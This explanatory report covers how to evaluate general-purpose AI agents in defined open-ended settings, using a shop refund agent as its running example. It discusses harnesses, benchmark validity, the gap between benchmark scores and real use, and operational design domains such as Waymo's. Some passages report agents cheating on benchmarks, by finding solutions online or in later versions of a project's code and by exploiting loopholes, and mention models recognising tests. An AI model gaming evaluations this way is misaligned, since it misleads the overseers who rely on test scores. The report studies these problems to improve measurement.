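# Evaluating general-purpose AI in defined open-ended environments

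## What an open-ended operating environment is

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system something to do and judges the result. If the product has a single job, such as reading number plates, the evaluator can work out what to test from that job. But people can use a general-purpose AI system for many different tasks, including some its maker did not plan for. One person may use it to draft a letter and another to repair software. To find out whether it will work well in a particular place, an evaluator first has to describe that place. Most real places are hard to describe because nobody can list everything that will happen in them, even when their boundaries are clear.

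The most common evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed, usually automatic, scoring method. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare. But their tasks stay the same between runs, while conditions in real use change. This difference matters most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to what happens.

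Suppose a small online shop puts an agent in charge of answering customers and issuing refunds. The agent can read the shop's orders and returns policy, and it can send money back through a payment service.

### Model, harness and system

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a shop's order records or remember yesterday's customer. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, a budget and a loop in which to act. The system that customers use consists of the model, the harness and any filters and databases the maker adds. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, shows how the same fault can have different effects in a model and in a system. A general-purpose model that makes things up may produce a false historical fact. A customer-service chatbot with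 the same tendency can produce a false refund policy, and an agent with access to payments can send out the wrong refund.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the harness's work into steps. In the shop, they would start when a customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked. The harness assembles a text from the shop's instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far, and passes it to the model. The model might respond with a request to look up the order. The harness reads the request, runs the lookup, handles any error, adds the result to the text, shortens older parts if the text is too long, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final reply or the harness stops the run.

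In the paper's notation, sₜ is everything the agent has stored at step t, and c is the harness's rule for choosing what to show the model. The model picks an action aₜ with a probability that depends only on c(sₜ). The harness then combines sₜ, aₜ and the observation oₜ from the environment into the next state, sₜ₊₁. The model therefore sees only the part of the order records that the harness shows it. If the harness leaves out the line recording that the shop has already refunded this lamp, even an excellent model may refund it again.

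Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of comparable strength, it often matters more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another in a shared harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% in a different harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that almost all such figures come from single runs, and that repeated runs of an unchanged agent differ by up to 6 points. They tested seven models in three harnesses, then repeated the same combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of pass-or-fail outcomes changed when the harness was swapped, and the same percentage changed when the run was repeated with the same harness. A statistical analysis in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*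 (2026) also suggests that the harness matters less, since the gap between the best and worst model across benchmarks was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

That last figure is weaker evidence against Zhang and colleagues' thesis than it seems. The thesis does not cover pools that mix very strong and very weak models, and the analysis gives each harness a single average effect for all models, which can hide large effects in particular pairings. In Liu and Han's runs, the harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that a length limit had cut off, and led a rival by 14 points with another. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, neither of two harnesses was consistently better across the four models that ran in both.

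The closest case to the shop is *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of compliance with banking conduct rules. Averaged over four models, its five harnesses differed by less than 5 points, but individual models could vary more. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first of the four when the harness included a reviewer, handling 93.6% of cases correctly, and last when it could reach the rules only by searching for them, at 82.1%. The exact ranks are uncertain with 156 cases per combination of model and harness, but a shopkeeper would still be unwise to rely on a compliance rate measured in someone else's harness.

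The environment also includes the computing resources available to the agent. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only those resources. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that were previously unavailable, such as installing large software packages that would otherwise have exhausted the memory.

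### The parts of an environment

The operating environment is everything outside the system that affects its work: users, tools, data, other parties, rules, time and what the system's actions can change. Tools are partly in the system and partly in the environment. For example, the code that lets the model call a payment service belongs to the harness, but the payment service, with its delays and outages, belongs to the environment. Six parts are enough to describe most environments, and a closed test differs from an open-ended setting in each.

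| Part | Closed test: a multiple-choice question | Open-ended setting: the shop |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can observe | The whole question | Messages and records, some incomplete or false |
| What it can do | Choose an answer | Reply, ask, look things up, pay, call a human |
| What state the world is in | Irrelevant | Orders, stock, refunds already paid |
| How that state changes | It does not | Through the agent's actions, and without them |
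| Who else acts | Nobody | Customers, staff, couriers, fraudsters |
| What counts as success | A match with the answer key | Correct records, rules kept, a fair result |

Agents usually have poorer information in real use than in a test. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to bring supplies to a hospital room without being told who may enter or when the ward must be quiet. In the paper's tests, agents had to cross grids with partial views, shifting rules and noisy signals. Model rankings were unstable, and a "weaker" model sometimes beat a stronger one because its strategy suited the kind of uncertainty it faced.

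Agents also handle change badly. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a test environment where conditions change partway through a task, a common failure was to continue the old plan, repeating similar tool calls without first checking the current conditions. The shop's agent would make this mistake if it kept promising a replacement lamp after the last one had sold. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) asked agents to assess the environment before and after a change, and in 36.3% of the eligible episodes the two assessments were identical.

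Success in an open-ended environment is hard to reduce to an answer key. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a trial as the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. But the final state may not capture everything that matters. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents at the cloud-management company MontyCloud that completed their tasks while departing from expected policies, which the existing checks did not detect. A fixed scorer can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The airline may not consider that a success, so someone has to decide whose interests count before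 the result can be scored.

Many tests fall between the table's two columns. A software benchmark may give the agent a working computer whose files change as the agent works, but fix the task and scoring and involve no other people or agents. Open-world evaluations are much closer to the right-hand column. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes these long, messy trials, which usually take place in the real world.

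### A domain that someone has to declare

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. These definitions work well for a number-plate reader, but the same article defines a general-purpose AI system by its capability to serve a variety of purposes. The central difficulty is that an evaluator has no domain in which to measure such a system's performance until somebody picks a purpose and states the conditions.

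*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023), written while the Act was still a draft, compared rival definitions of such systems and found that they share the lack of a fixed purpose. One test of generality it considered was to count the distinct tasks a system can perform, perhaps using O*NET, an occupational database with some 19,500 task statements. Such a count might show that a system is general, but it would not define a domain, because "answer customer complaints" doesn't specify whose customers they are, what the policy allows or how much the agent may spend. The list would also be incomplete, since a system's makers may not know everything it can do.

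Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without declared operating limits, a general model has so many possible applications that its risks are intractable to assess. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly.

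Evaluators can still learn some things before they know how a model will be used, such as whether anyone could use it to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats such capability claims separately from comparisons between systems and from tests of safeguards. Capability claims still need stated conditions. In one British government test of hacking ability, raising the agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. The conditions for a capability claim are those that a skilled and well-funded user could arrange. A claim about the refund agent depends on the shop's own conditions, which the model's maker can't supply.

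### What "open-ended" means

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an open-ended operating environment, and they use both "open-ended" and "environment" in different ways. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, treat open-endedness as a property of the AI system itself, relative to a human observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) also concerns systems that keep evolving and producing novel things, wherever they run. OpenAI's glossary defines the environment as the task setting in which a system is tested. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, use the word for the conditions and assumptions about the deployment setting, which evaluators must declare before testing starts. They use a separate term, "operational envelope",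 for the range of behaviour that counts as acceptable in that setting.

As a working definition, an open-ended environment is an operating environment whose boundary someone can state but whose situations nobody can list in full in advance. Engineers treat automated driving this way. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes an open and highly complex target environment, a design domain that fixes its boundaries, and driving situations within those boundaries that no one could list in full.

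The shop could state its boundary in a few lines: its own customers, orders from the past year, messages in English, refunds up to £200, and everything else passed to a member of staff. Yet even if only ten features of a case matter, such as the age of the order or the condition of the goods, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. That count excludes differences in how customers word their messages and in the sequence of events. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes the general point that the number of test samples an evaluator needs rises exponentially with the number of dimensions in the space of tasks. Under the definition, "Help anyone with anything" does not describe a defined environment because it has no boundary.

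An open-ended environment makes it hard to know which situations to test, whereas an open-ended question is hard to grade because it has many acceptable answers. "Write an apology for a late parcel" is an open-ended question, but nothing changes while the model writes, and an evaluator can give every model the same request. Whether a shop has refunded a certain order exactly once has a single right answer, but that answer may depend on a payment that failed silently and a customer who wrote in twice. An evaluator of customer-service agents faces both problems.

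### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the term to Cronbach and Meehl, who formalised it in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. A test of the shop agent's judgement about refunds would lack construct validity if every customer who deserved a refund happened to use the word "broken", because an agent could score perfectly just by reacting to that word.

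External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in other settings, especially in real use. A test might measure the judgement of a shop's customer-service agent well, but use only polite messages that include the order number. If real customers are angry and leave the number out, the score may not hold for them.

Many benchmarks are weak even on construct validity. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Bean and colleagues found that more than half of the benchmarks they reviewed had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and that slightly under half came with no reported justification or evidence of validity. Fixing these problems would not be enough to establish external validity. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported claim about a capability does not show that a benchmark result will hold in practice,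 because that requires separate evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists some things to check, including whether the test setting differs meaningfully from real use and whether the study tested for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. For the shop, the missing evidence could simply be how promptly its order records update, because an agent with sound judgement will still refuse valid refunds if deliveries show up in its data a day late.

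## How far benchmark results differ from results in use

Researchers have most often measured the difference between benchmark results and results in use in software development, where projects keep a record of every change to their code. In most of these measurements, the benchmark overstated how useful agents were. Some tests understate it, usually because they give an agent too few resources or leave out people who would normally help it.

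### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, an agent writes a change to the project's code, and an automatic grader accepts the change if it passes a set of tests. In a real project, the maintainers, the developers who look after it, also read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the main code.

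In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported how often maintainers would merge changes that the grader had accepted. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, and its sample covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

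A rejection can reflect a reviewer's taste as well as a fault in the code. To allow for this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68% of them. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

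The adjustment is rough because, with only 47 changes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. The published error bars don't include this uncertainty. But strict reviewing can't explain the whole gap. The result was much the same when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human-written changes met. Maintainers rejected many changes for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, but they rejected others because the code broke something else or failed to fix the original problem.

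The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* also reports the difference in terms of the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes according to the grader and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. These estimates are less stable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and the researchers had to extrapolate.

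Each agent in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually read the maintainer's comments and revise the change. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style. METR therefore does not conclude that the models are incapable of better work. The study shows how misleading a benchmark score could be for someone who uses it to predict whether maintainers would accept an agent's first attempt. It doesn't settle whether the gap between the maintainers' scores and the grader's is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

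The five models and the benchmark are now old. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2026 statement that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, applies something like the maintainers' standard to later models. Maintainers of 36 projects helped build its 150 tasks and listed the faults for which they would reject a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A change with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest are graded on quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

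Those figures suggest that writing mergeable code was still difficult for leading models in mid-2026. They can't show whether the 24-point gap has narrowed, because Lu and colleagues give no tests-only score for the same tasks. The maintainers set the criteria, but automatic tests and a language model judged each change. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, sells its own coding agent.

### From written code to software that people use

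A merged change is only an intermediate result. The company still needs the software to work, and somebody has to want it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year by using AI. Most developers started using the coding tools Cursor or Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out during the rollout, but the company's records don't show who used which model.

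At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That increase includes the effects of other changes at the company. The researchers then compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though these methods may understate a gain that grows with experience.

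The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, but reversals may also have stayed low because fewer people were checking the changes. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues had no direct data on defects, outages or how easy the new code will be to maintain. They take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out slower damage.

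The change in reviewing also makes it harder to compare benchmark results with "what a maintainer would merge". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that humans reviewed about 80% of those without detectable AI use. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. If reviewers read less closely, maintainers will merge more agent-written code even if the code is no better.

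Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, to agents that work unattended. Together, the tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the MIT Sloan School's September 2026 report on the study, notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for unattended agents, because these agents cannot release software directly.

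Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where 0 would mean that neither could replace the other at all. As a simplified illustration, take one stage with AI output A and human effort H, both starting at 1 and equally important. Final output is then

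Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If H stays the same, doubling A raises Y by 21%, and no increase in A can raise Y by more than 26%. A benchmark of code repairs measures something close to A, so even an accurate score would be a poor guide to the number of finished products.

Demirer and colleagues found an increase in new applications on Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, and little change on a fourth marketplace, SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the researchers can't tell which from their data. Their figures also omit software that companies build for internal use, so they would miss any gain there.

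### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Many biology benchmarks consist of questions written by experts, and leading models outperform experts on some of them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helps beginners with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was added in August.

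Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that success was about 1.4 times as likely with AI (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

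The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also measured what people could complete with help available, not what they had learned and could later repeat alone.

### Tests that make agents look worse

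A test that stops an agent after a fixed number of tokens may record a failure where a longer run would have succeeded. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated cyberattacks and found the 59% gain from a larger budget mentioned earlier. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same amount to performance.

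*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same cyber research, with models released between April 2025 and April 2026. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a 32-step attack, three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The researchers then gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, larger budgets than usual on benchmarks in other fields.

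| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
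| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, a small budget clearly lowers scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test that keeps its old budget limit may increasingly understate their ability.

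McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers and gave credit for the best one. In half the runs on these five benchmarks, the agent also learned how each answer had scored. This method suits some uses better than others. Someone attacking a computer can often see whether an attempt worked and try again, but an agent that sends a customer the wrong refund has already lost the shop's money, even if it then sends the right one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

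Incidental obstacles can also stop a capable agent. Kirgis and colleagues drew on logs of agents' runs and earlier reports to collect cases in which pop-up windows and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs, held agents back even as their other abilities improved. Tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some benchmarks. The team also re-examined a benchmark of airline customer service, using a measure that counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks, including mistakes by simulated users, had caused the benchmark to understate leading agents' performance on that measure by nearly 50%.

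When a CAPTCHA stops an agent during a test, whether the score is too low depends on the intended use. If an employee will be available to solve CAPTCHAs, the score understates how useful the agent would be, but the failure is a fair result if the agent will work alone overnight.

Most benchmarks provide no such employee and nobody to point out mistakes. The experiments with repeated answers give some idea of how much feedback helps. On SWE-Bench Pro, the chance to resubmit raised success by 12.7 points when agents received no information about their answers and by 16.0 points when they learned whether each was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 9.3 and 25.2 points. A maintainer's comments would usually contain more information than "right" or "wrong", so a round of review might close some of the gap in the merge study, though METR did not test how much.

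Records of real work also suggest that people can get a lot done with AI agents. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced changes that three AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These contributors build a coding agent, so they are presumably better than most people at using one.

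### Where the gap comes from

No standard adjustment can turn a benchmark score into a forecast of results in use. At least five separate causes can raise or lower a score, not counting models that behave differently because they recognise a test.

One reason for the difference is the selection of tasks. The human-written changes in the METR merge study averaged about 17 lines of code, while those in an earlier, smaller comparison by the same group averaged more than 500. The age of the code may also matter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A benchmark made mostly of small repairs or new projects would poorly represent work on a large, old program.

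Selection can also distort studies of real work. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up, but warns that the trial's method has become unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial was losing the tasks on which AI might have helped most.

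Scoring can miss quality even when the tasks are well chosen. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that passing a benchmark's tests is evidence only about the behaviour those tests cover. One FrontierCode task asks an agent to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program's output was the same, so the code would pass an ordinary test, but a later change to the function could split the warning in two. Scoring can also be too harsh. Kirgis and colleagues list a case in which a benchmark underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because its limits on acceptable answers were too narrow.

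Loopholes let an agent earn a score without doing the intended work. NIST, the US standards institute, explained in late 2025 that agents are especially likely to find them because they can write and run code, and many can search the internet. NIST counts a solution as cheating for measurement purposes if it defeats the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no written rule. On SWE-bench Verified, agents found later versions of the code by searching a project's history. The testing company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks they were taking. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, since a model that works as the evaluator intended may score lower than one that looks up the answer.

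How much cheating matters varies from test to test. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, used an AI tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. On the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet, one for o3 and none for the other models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that newer models still break test rules. Benchmark makers have begun to respond. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the current version of that benchmark allows ordinary internet use but gives a score of zero to runs that consulted a source containing the solution.

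Many tests leave out the other parties involved in real use, which can raise or lower a score. An agent tested without a maintainer doesn't have to satisfy one, but it can't learn from one either. Biology benchmarks leave out beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the benchmark's questions and use the right technical terms. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have closed the gap.

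The last cause is limited resources. A test with a small budget understates what a well-funded user could achieve, and a test with a very large budget overstates what most users will get. At the company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish performance across a range of budgets, so that readers can find the result for the amount they would spend. For a shop that can afford only a few pence per customer message, that result may be much lower than the headline score.

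## Writing down the boundary and contents of the environment

Forecasting how a system will perform in use requires first writing down the conditions in which people will use it. Automated-driving engineers have the most practice at this, because their cars operate in open-ended environments and a mistake can kill someone.

### The operational design domain in driving

The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at level 0 to full automation at level 5. It also contains the usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system or feature. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design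 Domain* that the ODD matters most from level 3 upwards, where the system does all the driving. A level 4 car might drive only in one area or in certain weather, while a level 5 car would have to cope with any road conditions a human driver could manage.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, separates the ODD from the document that describes it. The ODD is a set of situations and may be infinite. The document is a finite list of statements, each of which limits one attribute of the surroundings or of the car's operation. In Shakeri's example, the car may drive only on motorways, where the rules prohibit pedestrians, and at up to 60 km/h. In symbols, the three statements are

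A₁ = motorway, A₂ = false, A₃ < 60 km/h,

where A₁ is the type of road, A₂ is whether a pedestrian is present and A₃ is the speed. At any given time and place, each statement is either true or false, and the car is inside its ODD when all three are true.

Small differences in wording can move the boundary. Shakeri's sentence allows a speed of exactly 60 km/h, but the formula doesn't. The sentence also requires a road where pedestrians are not allowed, while the formula requires that no pedestrian is present. If a driver whose car has broken down walks along the motorway, the automated car is still inside its ODD according to the sentence but outside it according to the formula. Shakeri kept the example simple on purpose, but an evaluator would have to choose between the two conditions before deciding whether a test with a stranded driver counts.

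ASAM OpenODD, an industry standard for writing ODDs that both people and computers can read, groups attributes under three headings. Scenery covers road types and infrastructure, environment covers conditions such as weather and lighting, and dynamic objects include vehicles and pedestrians. OpenODD also requires authors to choose whether anything they don't list is excluded (restrictive mode) or included (permissive mode). For example, an ODD that lists motorways and bridges but not tunnels excludes tunnels only in restrictive mode.

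Restrictive mode is safer when the author forgets something. If the ODD doesn't mention tunnels, for example, the car stays out of them, even though it might have handled them. But nobody could list every harmless detail of a road, so a fully restrictive ODD might exclude a street because of an unusual lamp post. OpenODD therefore lets authors set the mode separately for each attribute, so they could be restrictive about types of road and permissive about street furniture.

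Manufacturers' public descriptions are much looser than this. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum examined the descriptions of ten commercial driving systems from comma.ai, GMC and Tesla, and found that they often list excluded conditions. GMC's Super Cruise excludes "rain", comma.ai excludes "heavy rain", and Tesla uses each term for different features. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the rain GMC excludes has to be heavier or lighter than the rain comma.ai excludes.

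The researchers then compared images from comma.ai's own driving data with the ODD of its system, openpilot. In samples of 500 images from each of two datasets, 46.4% and 42.4% were outside the ODD. Half of each sample consisted of images on which different versions of the software disagreed sharply about steering, so these percentages don't describe the datasets as a whole. Among images on which the versions agreed, 23.6% and 11.2% were outside. The researchers also found a hiking trail and a drive-through restaurant lane that were inside the ODD as worded, because a list of exclusions, like permissive mode, allows anything that nobody thought to exclude.

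### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had to redraw the boundary of where its cars could drive several times in 2026. It had started using California freeways in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

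Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo changed its approved scope of operation to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked closed with cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a Reuters report in French.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The DMV cited the construction zones and an incident in which a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's service on ordinary streets continued and that the company suspended freeway trips in its other markets. Waymo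 says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The DMV's freeway ban is a much cruder boundary than the one Waymo had tried five days earlier, but it is much easier to enforce. Waymo needs only a map to keep its cars off freeways, whereas keeping them out of closed lanes requires knowing which lanes are closed, either from road data before the trip or from the car's sensors during it. The ban also rules out many trips that the cars would have completed safely. Waymo made a similar trade-off after a recall over flooded roads earlier in the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, which made Waymo less reliant on its cars' ability to recognise deep water.

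An ODD is therefore useful only to the extent that somebody can tell when the system has left it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats this as a separate task, and says that a system's internal model of its ODD is always an approximation, so a car may be inside its ODD and still meet something its model doesn't cover. Engineers also have to decide what the system should do in these situations. Automated cars at the higher levels must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" when they can't continue, for example by pulling over and stopping.

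The boundary can move outwards again if evidence supports it. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes and was still working on a permanent fix, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

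### From roads to general AI systems

Engineers in other fields have adapted the ODD. The EU's aviation safety agency applies nearly the same definition to any machine-learning component. For farm machines, Felske and colleagues add a layer that describes the agricultural work, because a task such as seeding or threshing has its own requirements for the machine's speed, path and timing.

Driving attributes such as road and weather don't apply to a refund agent. Khlaaf, who also proposed a separate assessment of each intended use, replaces them with five categories that could apply to any AI system. Khlaaf wrote the paper in March 2023 and posted it as a preprint in June 2026. The "vector" in the list is the part of the system, its data or its surroundings through which a hazard can arise or spread.

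| Category | Some of Khlaaf's entries | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Health, law, manufacturing and commerce | Refunds for online purchases |
| Users and agents | End users, data subjects, humans in the loop | Customers, staff who take over cases |
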